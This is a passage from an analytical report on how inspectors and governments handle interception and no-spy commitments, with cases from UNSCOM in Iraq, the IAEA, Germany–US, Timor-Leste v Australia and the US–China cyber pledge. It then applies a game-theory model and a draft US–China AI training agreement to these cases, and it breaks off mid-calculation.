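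The two superpowers also spied on each other throughout the Cold War, whether or not they were signing treaties. Spying may have been necessary for their agreements, but it cannot explain why they reached one in 1972 and not in 1962. The larger changes between those years were that satellites became good enough to count launchers and both governments decided to allow this.

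## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and their secret listening operation

The United States checked SALT I from a distance because the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors. United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s had a legal right to go anywhere in the country, but from 1996 they still recorded the coded radio messages of the Iraqi units that were hiding evidence from them. The recordings helped the inspectors understand Iraq's methods, but the United States kept some of the resulting intelligence for itself. When this became public in 1999, it damaged the inspectors' claim to be neutral.

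### Why the inspectors began to listen

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, dealt with Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq had to declare everything it held and accept immediate inspection, and economic sanctions would continue until it had disarmed. Iraq formally accepted these terms with the ceasefire, so it had consented to the inspections, although it had just lost a war and had little choice.

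Iraq began hiding equipment from the inspectors almost at once. The Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) describes an early inspection at which a base commander refused to admit the team but let some members climb a water tower just inside the gate. From there they saw trucks leaving by the back. The inspectors gave chase, Iraqis fired over their heads, and the inspectors' photographs showed that the trucks were carrying calutrons, huge magnets for enriching uranium.

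By 1995 many inspectors nevertheless thought Iraq had handed over most of its weapons. That August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan and described large programmes they had missed. Kamel had commanded the Special Security Organization (SSO), which guarded Saddam and hid the weapons. UNSCOM now wanted to know how Iraq hid them.

UNSCOM already depended on governments for intelligence. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer on UNSCOM's staff, took the plane's photographs to Israel, where analysts could add what they knew about a building. In 1995 Ritter asked the Israelis for radio scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved these "special collection missions" in 1996.

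### From portable scanners to automatic equipment

Much of the public account comes from a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, who relied on American and UN officials. Klevnas reproduced the article in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, a message to a discussion list. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors recorded the messages on commercial equipment. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded and translated them. The inspectors soon mapped the frequencies used by the SSO, the Special Republican Guard and other bodies close to Saddam.

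Frontline describes how Ritter combined the listening with his inspections. A team arrived unannounced to provoke the Iraqis, the U-2 photographed any suspicious movements, and inspectors on the ground monitored the radio traffic. In Frontline's account, the CIA, not Israel, provided the listening devices.

The recordings included warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were on their way, and instructions to hide forbidden material. They were decoded abroad, too late to help the inspectors at the gate. The delay mattered because, according to the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Iraq changed its concealment methods every 30 days. Officials told the *Post* that the intercepts were useful for understanding Iraq's techniques.

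UNSCOM's best-known discoveries of these years came from other sources. Kamel's defection led it to a germ warfare plant at Al Hakam. Acting on an Israeli tip, divers found missile gyroscopes that Iraq had dumped in the Tigris. In September 1997 an inspector opened a briefcase at a food laboratory and found SSO papers about biological work.

The intercepts were also better evidence that Iraq was hiding something than that it had weapons. A guard who orders colleagues to move boxes may be hiding a missile part, old documents or something that concerns the president's safety. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that a UN panel concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes no longer existed, though it saw critical gaps in what was known about biological weapons. American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

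In March 1998 the United States took over the listening. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic equipment that monitored frequencies of interest to the National Security Agency (NSA) and relayed the messages by satellite to NSA headquarters. American officials said this protected the inspectors, whose lives would have been in danger if the Iraqis had found the scanners. Ritter said the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the intelligence.

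After the change, UNSCOM could no longer judge the intelligence it was getting. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones, and only to Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Some UNSCOM officials believed the NSA was deliberately working slowly to hide how capable it was. The Americans insisted that they passed on everything relevant, and at one point let UNSCOM officials visit headquarters to inspect the raw material.

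### The disclosures of 1999

The SSO used the same encrypted radio frequencies to hide weapons and to protect Saddam. Anyone listening for evidence of weapons would therefore also learn about his security, as Ekeus told members of the Security Council in early 1997. The United States wanted Saddam out of power and had an obvious use for that information. David Kay, who had led early nuclear inspections, told Frontline that working with intelligence agencies was "always a bargain with the devil."

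In early January 1999 the *Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence on Saddam's security services. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials at first called the information a by-product of the inspections and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. A day later, the *Post* article in Klevnas reported that officials had confirmed the operation. They said the United States gave UNSCOM what was relevant to its work and kept the rest. This included material that might help destabilise Saddam's government, though officials said it had proved of little value.

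CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman as saying in March that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM "was used for Iraqi regime-change activities." Both statements could be true if the United States kept the material and never used it, but nobody outside the American government could check.

Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, said the United States had taken over the whole programme and that UNSCOM no longer knew what was being collected. He also claimed that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, and might have organised it. CBS News notes that he did not offer proof of all his claims. Ritter knew the operation first-hand, but he had a grievance. The United States had cut off his access to the intercepts, and the FBI was investigating whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. Butler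 flatly denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States.

On 2 March the *Post* disclosed a separate operation. UNSCOM had video cameras at Iraqi weapons facilities, and its staff had to drive out to collect the tapes. The United States offered to build radio relays that would send the pictures to Baghdad. According to the *Post*, the technicians who installed them were working for American intelligence and hid antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Most of these messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. Annan, the UN secretary-general, denied knowing about the operation, as did Butler and Ekeus. Ekeus told Frontline that it was "a fatal lack of judgment."

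| | Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Automatic equipment, from March 1998 | Antennas in the camera relays, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected | UNSCOM inspectors | The United States | American technicians on loan to UNSCOM |
| Who decoded | Britain, Israel and the United States | NSA | Presumably the United States |
| What UNSCOM received | Full transcripts from Israel | A selection, for Butler and Duelfer only | Nothing |
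| Did UNSCOM know? | Yes | Yes | No, according to its chairmen |

UNSCOM had a mandate to find weapons that Iraq was hiding, so the first arrangement was arguably part of its job. The camera antennas could not be justified this way. They turned a device that Iraq had accepted for verification into a means of spying on its army, which gave every state inspected later a reason to distrust equipment it had not built itself.

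Ritter believed that the United States had also used his team's work to choose targets when it and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. He said that at a barracks in Tikrit, the bombs hit the buildings where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Butler strongly doubted that the team's work had been used, because the Pentagon had so many other sources. A press report on the Global Policy Forum site lists the SSO among the targets, along with the home of the man who ran the concealment effort. Whether or not Ritter was right, Iraq had seen the organizations that UNSCOM was investigating come under attack. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, that inspection must not give the other side too great an advantage, addresses the danger that inspections could help an attacker.

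### Why UNSCOM ended

The inspectors had already left Iraq when the first newspaper reports appeared in January 1999, so the disclosures did not drive them out. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* gives the sequence. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. UNSCOM and IAEA staff left Baghdad immediately before the American and British air strikes in December. After the strikes, but before the newspaper reports, Iraq refused even to discuss their return until the Security Council had lifted sanctions.

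The Security Council was also divided over sanctions. China, France and Russia had been calling for some easing since the early 1990s, partly for commercial reasons, and by 1999 they wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring to prevent Iraq from rearming. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. Because of this division, UNSCOM would have had trouble returning to Iraq even if it had done nothing wrong.

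The spying reports made UNSCOM's return much less likely. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage, and in late 1997 it gave that as its reason for expelling the Americans among them. Now American officials had confirmed part of the charge. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and in February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Kay blamed Iraq for undermining UNSCOM but thought Ritter's public charges had effectively ended it. The charges could hardly have done so much damage if the United States had not kept some of the intercepts for itself.

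### New rules for UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inherited its mandate. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Appoints Head of New Iraq Commission*, China, France and Russia abstained from the vote. UNMOVIC's first head was Hans Blix, a former director of the IAEA.

Blix's organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April, changed who employed the inspectors. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries, but most of UNMOVIC's staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to seek or receive instructions from any government. Blix could accept experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances, and had to approve each case himself.

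The plan also restricted how UNMOVIC would handle intelligence. Only Blix and one office would receive what governments provided, and the head of that office would share sensitive information only with people Blix named. The flow of intelligence had to be "one-way only" and concern only UNMOVIC's mandate. Arms Control Today's *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* links these precautions to the allegations of January 1999. The plan's list of methods UNMOVIC would need includes surprise inspections, interviews, samples, photographs and flights, but does not include intercepting messages.

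The one-way rule still let UNMOVIC ask providers to clarify what they had sent and tell them what would interest it, and such requests can reveal what inspectors have found. The rules also could not stop a government from secretly recruiting a UN employee or from listening to Iraq on its own, but they could make it harder for a government to use the inspectors as cover. The rules were tested only briefly, because Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002 and the inspectors left before the invasion in March 2003.

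### Spying on the inspectors

Inspectors can also have their own communications intercepted. Linzer (2004), in *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*, reported that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, the director of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. ElBaradei had questioned American intelligence on Iraq and was taking a cautious approach to Iran. Officials were searching the transcripts for material that might help them deny him a third term. To block him, they needed the votes of a little more than a third of the agency's 35-member board.

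Three officials who had read the transcripts said they contained no evidence of misconduct. Some in the administration thought ElBaradei had shown bias by trying to help Iran through a diplomatic crisis, while others considered the calls ordinary diplomacy. An IAEA spokesman said the agency had "always assumed that this kind of thing goes on."

The disclosure seems to have helped ElBaradei. Diplomats told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that it had damaged the American campaign, and Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term* reports that no rival came forward. But the campaign was already struggling because Washington's preferred candidate, the Australian foreign minister, would not run.

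In this case the United States was a powerful member of the agency, not the country under inspection, and it wanted influence over the person who would judge Iran. A promise between two states not to intercept each other's messages would not prohibit that kind of spying unless it also protected the inspectors.

An inspected state has a more direct reason to spy on inspectors, since it can prepare if it knows what they suspect. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) describes documents that Israeli intelligence took from Iran in 2018. According to the documents, Iranian officials used what they called "intelligence methods" to obtain confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. They wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

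In May 2025 the IAEA itself made a similar accusation, telling member states it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said this dated back a few years. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that the documents included questions inspectors planned to ask, and that the IAEA did not explain how Iran got them. Iran may have hacked the agency, or a member government or an agent inside the agency may have leaked them. Iran called the accusation slander and complained that the agency had offered no proof, in a reply the IAEA published as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

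### How the IAEA uses national intelligence

The IAEA accepts information from governments and compares it with what its inspectors find, but does not intercept communications itself. In remarks on the US government's International Information Programs site, Blix said that the agency wanted intelligence from several sources because some of it was disinformation. The agency also had to keep the material secure, or governments would withhold their best information.

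North Korea was an early test. In May 1992 it gave the agency a first declaration of its nuclear material and said it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. In a briefing that the IAEA (1993) later published, Blix told the Security Council that samples suggested it had done so several times. The declared plutonium did not match the declared waste, so there was probably more of each. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide.

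The agency was therefore interested in another government's information about possible waste sites. In September 1992 two officials visited one of them and saw what looked like a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures from national technical means, taken during the building's construction, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a likely waste site being covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs. The officials also visited a location that turned out to be unrelated to nuclear work, and the agency dropped it.

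In February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection of the two suspect sites and showed the agency's board, in a closed session, the pictures that had led inspectors to them. North Korea refused access and on 12 March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its agreement with the agency.

North Korea had objected that the agency was using information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), officials replied that their own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, and that they could not ignore what they knew about the sites. This was a strong answer because the case did not depend on the pictures alone. A transcript of a telephone call would have been harder to use. The board could see a buried building for itself, but it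 would have had to take the supplying government's word that a conversation was genuine, complete and correctly translated. Showing the transcript might also have exposed the source.

Some of the information governments give the IAEA may still come from interception. If two states stopped reading each other's messages, they would have less to pass on to a shared inspectorate or to an international body for AI.

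Iran repeated North Korea's objection more forcefully in June 2025. It complained that the IAEA's findings relied on documents from Israel, which Iran accused of sabotage and of assassinating its nuclear scientists. Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026) reports that a year later the agency was still asking Iran what had happened to its enriched uranium.

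## Written promises not to spy, 2013 to 2015

Between 2013 and 2015, three governments sought explicit commitments against spying. Germany asked the United States to stop spying on it, but received only a presidential assurance about the leaders of close allies. Timor-Leste persuaded the International Court of Justice to protect its communications with its lawyers against Australian spying. The United States and China pledged not to help their companies by hacking to steal business secrets.

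Each commitment was much narrower than a general promise not to read another government's messages.

| | Obama's assurance, January 2014 | Court order, March 2014 | US–China pledge, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made or owed it | The United States | Australia | Both governments |
| What it put off limits | Communications of close allies' heads of state and government | Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers about its disputes with Australia | Cyber theft of business secrets to help companies |
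| Main gap | A "compelling national security purpose", and everyone below the leader | Timor-Leste's other communications | Theft for any other purpose |
| Legal force | No duty owed to other countries | Binding while the case lasted | A political commitment |

### Germany's request for a no-spy agreement

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of the agency's documents. That August Germany announced that it would negotiate an agreement with the United States not to spy on each other (Associated Press, 2014). In October news broke that the NSA had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. AICGS's *Why Spy on Merkel?* (2013) dates the start of the tapping to 2002, before she became chancellor. Merkel responded, "Eavesdropping among friends is simply not done," which became as well known in Germany as Stimson's sentence is in the United States.

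The Germans wanted the agreement to protect politicians and officials as well as the chancellor, and they wanted the NSA to obey German law in Germany. DW's *No-spy agreement fails* quotes a German magazine's complaint that Obama would guarantee neither. According to AlterNet's *U.S. May Continue to Spy on German Political Leaders* (2014), the Americans refused to tell Germany when they had tapped Merkel's phone or to let the Germans see the top floor of the US embassy in Berlin, where they suspected there was a listening post. Germany told the Obama administration that it would consider such a post a breach of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

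Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, led the negotiations for Germany and by January 2014 had little hope of success. Leyendecker and Mascolo (2014), in *The Americans Lied to Us*, reported that the United States would not promise to refrain from spying on German government and political officials. Merkel's and Obama's national security advisers, Christoph Heusgen and Susan Rice, also discussed the dispute. According to the Belfer Center, Obama would promise only not to monitor Merkel's phone, and the Germans called off the talks. A *New York Times* report from that spring, reposted by Artepolítica, found that officials in Berlin and Washington gave sharply different accounts of who was responsible.

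The United States had little reason to accept Germany's terms. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that leaders' intentions had been a basic target throughout his fifty years in intelligence. In February 2014 Obama said the United States did not have "a no-spy agreement" with any country, according to *German official doubtful on binding no-spy deal* (2014). If he had signed one with Germany, other allies would probably have asked for the same. The NSA was also much larger than the BND, so a mutual promise would have required the United States to give up more.

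### What Obama promised instead

Obama made a unilateral promise in a speech on 17 January 2014 (White House, 2014). He said he had told the intelligence agencies not to monitor the heads of state and government of "our close friends and allies" unless there was "a compelling national security purpose". He added that if he wanted to know what these leaders thought, he would phone them.

He did not say which countries counted as close friends or who would decide whether a purpose was compelling. He said that American agencies would continue to gather information about "the intentions of governments", as other countries' services did. The NSA could therefore still read the messages of a chancellor's ministers and advisers, and learn much of what the chancellor was thinking.

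In March a spokeswoman for the National Security Council told The Intercept (2014) that the United States was not monitoring Merkel's communications and would not do so, but she declined to rule out spying on other senior German officials. Obama told a German interviewer that the chancellor would have nothing to worry about as long as he was president, according to a transcript in the files of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. A later president could withdraw the instruction without breaking any agreement with Germany.

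A promise from the United States alone would also have left Germany exposed to spying by its partners. The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the British agency GCHQ had hacked into a German satellite communications company. Britain and the United States share much of what they collect, and an agreement between Germany and the United States would not have bound Britain. To close this gap, the agreement would have had to ban requesting or accepting intercepted messages from others.

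### German spying on partners

Germany was itself breaking the rule it wanted the United States to accept. heise online's *Eavesdropping among friends is okay* recounts the disclosures. In 2014 the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that the BND had spied on Hillary Clinton when she was US secretary of state. In March 2015 it emerged that the BND had also spied for years on institutions in EU and NATO countries, using targets supplied by the NSA. In 2017 Merkel defended her famous sentence before a parliamentary inquiry and called the BND's failure to follow it a "deficit".

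In January 2026 the journalist Holger Stark reported that the BND had also listened to Obama's telephone calls from Air Force One. The plane's encryption was unreliable, and the BND knew about a dozen of the frequencies it used. According to heise's summary, the BND kept the transcripts in a single folder, which only the BND's president, his deputy and one department head saw. They then destroyed the transcripts and included the contents in general reports for the chancellor's office without naming the source. Merkel reportedly knew nothing about it, and the United States was never on the government's official list of targets.

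This account depends on Stark's unnamed insiders, and the BND has not commented. The interception was regular according to heise, but Stark, quoted by Nasha Niva, said that the BND listened when it could. According to Le Figaro's *Barack Obama was allegedly spied on by Germany for years* (2026), the surveillance ended in 2014. The BND may therefore have been listening to Obama while negotiating the no-spy agreement with his government.

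If Stark is right, Merkel could have signed that agreement in good faith while the BND was already violating it. The BND had hidden this operation from her, and a head of government can keep such a promise only if the intelligence services comply. After the Clinton story, her chief of staff, Peter Altmaier, reportedly ordered the BND to stop spying on allies, but he probably did not know about the calls from Air Force One. Each government would need some way to check its own agencies before such an agreement could give the other much assurance.

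### Timor-Leste's case against Australia

Timor-Leste, a small country north of Australia, depends heavily on oil and gas under the sea between the two. In 2006 they signed a treaty on sharing it, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014) values at $40 billion. A former Australian spy later alleged that Australia had bugged the Timorese side during the negotiations. Timor-Leste began an arbitration, arguing that the treaty was invalid because Australia, by spying, had not negotiated in good faith.

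On 3 December 2013 agents of Australia's domestic security service, ASIO, searched the Canberra office of Bernard Collaery, one of Timor-Leste's lawyers. They took documents and data, some of which concerned the arbitration and possible negotiations over the maritime boundary. Two weeks later Timor-Leste took Australia to the International Court of Justice and asked for temporary protection while the judges considered the case.

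Timor-Leste wanted Australia to hand over the material and list everyone who had seen it. It also asked for an assurance that Australia would not intercept Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers anywhere, or "cause or request" anyone else to do so. This wording would have barred Australia from asking an ally to listen instead. The proposed US–German agreement would have needed to address such requests too.

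Australia replied with a written undertaking from its attorney-general, dated 21 January 2014. He promised that he would not look at the material and that no part of the government would use it in the arbitration, the court case or negotiations about the Timor Sea. The government could still use the material for national security, including possible prosecutions.

In *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the International Court of Justice found that Australia's undertaking was not enough. The judges presumed that Australia would keep its word, but once officials had read the documents for national security purposes, the contents could reach other people, and the harm might be impossible to remedy. The undertaking also covered only the seized papers, not Timor-Leste's future conversations with its lawyers.

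On 3 March 2014 the Court ordered three temporary measures:

- Australia had to ensure that nobody used the seized material to Timor-Leste's disadvantage before the case ended (12 votes to 4).
- Australia had to keep the material and all copies sealed until the Court decided otherwise (12 votes to 4).
- Australia could not interfere "in any way" when Timor-Leste communicated with its lawyers about the arbitration, future talks on the maritime boundary or related proceedings, including the court case (15 votes to 1).

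Ian Callinan was the only judge to oppose the ban on interference. Australia had chosen him for the case because the Court had no Australian member. Three judges who voted against the other measures supported the ban.

The Court based the protection on the equality of states. A state that settles a dispute through arbitration or negotiation would expect to prepare its case without interference from its opponent. The judges therefore found it plausible that Timor-Leste had a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers. They did not decide whether the right existed or how far it extended. Australia argued that any such right had exceptions, including crime, fraud and threats to national security.

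The order did not protect everything that the bugging had allegedly exposed. It covered ministers' discussions with their lawyers about the lowest share of the gas Timor-Leste would accept, but did not clearly cover the same discussions among ministers alone. The Court also left out the ban on causing or requesting interception by others, although the words "in any way" might have covered it. It did not grant Timor-Leste's request for a list of people who had seen the material, and it did not set up a way to check for new interception.

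The case never reached a judgment on the seizure. Both governments asked for time to seek a settlement, so the hearings due to begin on 17 September 2014 did not take place. LSJ's *Timor-Leste v Australia* notes that a settlement would end both the order and Australia's undertakings. Australia returned the documents in May 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped the case that June, ending a ban on interference that had lasted fifteen months.

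Governments negotiating an AI agreement could write a similar rule for communications with their lawyers and delegations. They would have to decide whether to include a national security exception. Obama's assurance to allied leaders had one, and a similar exception in Australia's undertaking was one of the main reasons the judges found that undertaking inadequate.

### The US–China pledge of 2015

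On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information. The pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both governments published the same wording, the White House in its *FACT SHEET* (2015) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

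The pledge did not provide for inspections. The governments agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, to hold a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and to set up a hotline for disputes over these requests. The word "knowingly" in the pledge left room for denial. At the leaders' press conference, Obama said Xi had told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Obama accepted this, but wanted Xi to show that the government was not sponsoring the theft.

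By its own account, the United States was promising to continue its existing practice, while it wanted China to change. Obama had said in January 2014 that the United States did not collect intelligence to help American companies, and he repeated this beside Xi. He also said he would watch whether words were "followed by actions", and mentioned that he could impose sanctions on people and organisations that stole from American companies.

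### Chinese hacking before and after the pledge

The best early evidence on whether China kept its promise comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, used its investigations of break-ins and data from its monitoring services to review the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It counted a compromise only when a group had entered a victim's network remotely. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 of them in the networks of American organisations.

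Chinese intrusions fell sharply. FireEye counted more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye had tracked about 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but from September 2015 to June 2016 it found only 13 breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that breaches had fallen 90 per cent in two years and that American security executives and government advisers thought China seemed to be keeping its pledge.

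But most of the fall came before the pledge. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye suggests other causes. Xi was centralising the armed forces' hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private profit. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, reported that American intelligence officials largely shared the view that the change was part of Xi's effort to bring the military under his control. In February 2013 a report by Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, had traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese military unit. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with economic espionage, its first such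 case against foreign government personnel, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. The timing of the change fits the charges well, but the military reforms were under way at the same time, and FireEye's data cannot separate the effects of the two.

The data have other limits. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and it could have mistaken groups that had learned to hide better for groups that had stopped. Victims often discover intrusions months late, so a report published in June 2016 probably missed some from that spring. These problems could exaggerate the drop from more than 70 to fewer than five, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

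By 2018 the US government had concluded that China was breaking the pledge. In March the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese intrusions into American companies' networks were continuing. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said this violated the pledge. China denied the accusation, and no court has tried the two men. The pledge may have helped keep commercial hacking down for a year or two, but did not end it.

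### Espionage that the pledge allowed

The pledge did not restrict spying for national security. In June 2015 the United States had disclosed the theft of personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management, which affected more than 21 million people. American officials suspected China. The same theft after the pledge would not have broken it, because the theft was apparently meant to help spies, not companies.

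The two purposes are hard to tell apart in practice. An investigator can often see which files a hacker opened, but not who used them afterwards. FireEye also describes a "gray area" of stolen data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military and economic ends equally well. In one case a group entered an American software company's network in 2012, returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and looked at files on the same work in 2016.

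Frontier AI has both commercial and military uses, so the pledge would cover only some thefts of it. A Chinese agency would break the pledge if it stole an American model's weights and gave them to a Chinese company to sell, but not if it stole the same weights to study their military uses. In the second case, the agency could still pass the weights to a company later. The pledge would also allow either government to read an AI company's email to find out whether it was secretly training a forbidden model. Governments could therefore still use interception for verification, but the company would have almost no protection.

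### When it pays to keep such a promise

A simple repeated game shows when a government has enough reason to keep a mutual promise not to intercept. In each period, each of two governments either reads the other's messages or abstains. For one of them, let R be the payoff when both abstain, P the payoff when both read, and T the payoff when it reads while the other abstains, with T > R > P. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, δ is the weight this government puts on the next period, and d is the chance per period that the other government discovers a breach. After a discovery, both governments read in every later period.

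A government that breaks the promise for one period gains T − R immediately. With probability d it then loses R − P in every later period, a loss worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. It pays to keep the promise only when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

δd(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

The same condition applies to a government that plans to read in every period until the other side finds out. With the invented values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, d must be at least about 0.11. If d is zero, the left side is zero and the promise never holds. For Britain, d was close to zero at the London conference, where it read Stimson's telegrams without his noticing.

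The table changes one of these values at a time.

| Change | Lowest d at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| The government cares less about the future (δ = 0.7) | 0.43 |
| The secrets are worth more (T = 12) | 0.50 |
| Mutual reading is only slightly worse than mutual restraint (P = 2.5) | 0.44 |
| Discovery also brings a one-time penalty of 10 in the next period | 0.07 |

Frontier AI might raise T greatly, since one stolen model could be worth years of research. If T is above 21 and the other values stay the same, the promise fails even when discovery is certain.

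The model assumes that payoffs stay the same, neither side knows when the relationship will end, and a victim who discovers interception knows who did it. It also leaves out false alarms. A third country's hackers could make an honest government look guilty, leading the other government to end its restraint by mistake. The assumption that R is greater than P matters most for an AI agreement. If each side relied on interception to confirm that the other was not training in secret, both might be better off reading each other's communications than abstaining.

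Spying between the United States and Germany took years to come to light. If a period is a year, a d of 0.11 means that a government reading continuously would go about nine years, on average, before the other side found out. The tap on Merkel's phone became public about eleven years after it reportedly began, and the interception of Obama's calls became public more than a decade after it reportedly stopped. The true chance of discovery is probably lower than these cases suggest, because they include only spying that was exposed.

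The United States may also have preferred both sides reading each other's communications to neither doing so, because it was much better at it. P would then be greater than R, and a broad promise would not be worth keeping, however likely a violation was to be discovered. Obama's narrower promise was easier to keep because the NSA could still learn about Merkel from the people around her. Tapping her phone again would therefore have gained it less, and a second scandal would have been damaging.

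Timor-Leste had little ability to read Australian messages, so it could not threaten Australia with interception in return. Its legal action did, however, put Australia at risk of losing the terms it had allegedly gained by spying, if the arbitrators found the 2006 treaty invalid. Breaking the Court's order would also have been a clear violation of international law. But Timor-Leste learned of the alleged bugging from a former Australian spy, and the raid on its lawyer's office probably made other insiders less willing to come forward.

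The United States also had to deter China with something other than retaliation in kind. It said it did not steal secrets for its companies, so China had no reason to expect American commercial theft if the pledge collapsed. China had more to fear from criminal charges and sanctions, and its hacking had already begun to fall around the time of the first charges. Violations were probably more likely to be discovered than in the other two cases, because companies paid firms like FireEye to look for intruders. However, those firms could more easily show that someone had broken in than that the Chinese government had ordered the break-in to help a Chinese company.

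## A draft US–China agreement on AI training and the place of intelligence in it

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that would limit AI training. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that doubts developers will learn to control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before they build it. They acknowledge that governments lack the political will to sign such an agreement. The draft details how the United States and China would check on each other, and it relies heavily on their intelligence services.

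### What the draft limits

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Other training | Above 10²² operations | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
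| Small training runs | Below 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin, because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the limit could match one that originally needed nine times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

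The limit on clusters supports the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second, so they reach the level that needs approval in

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds

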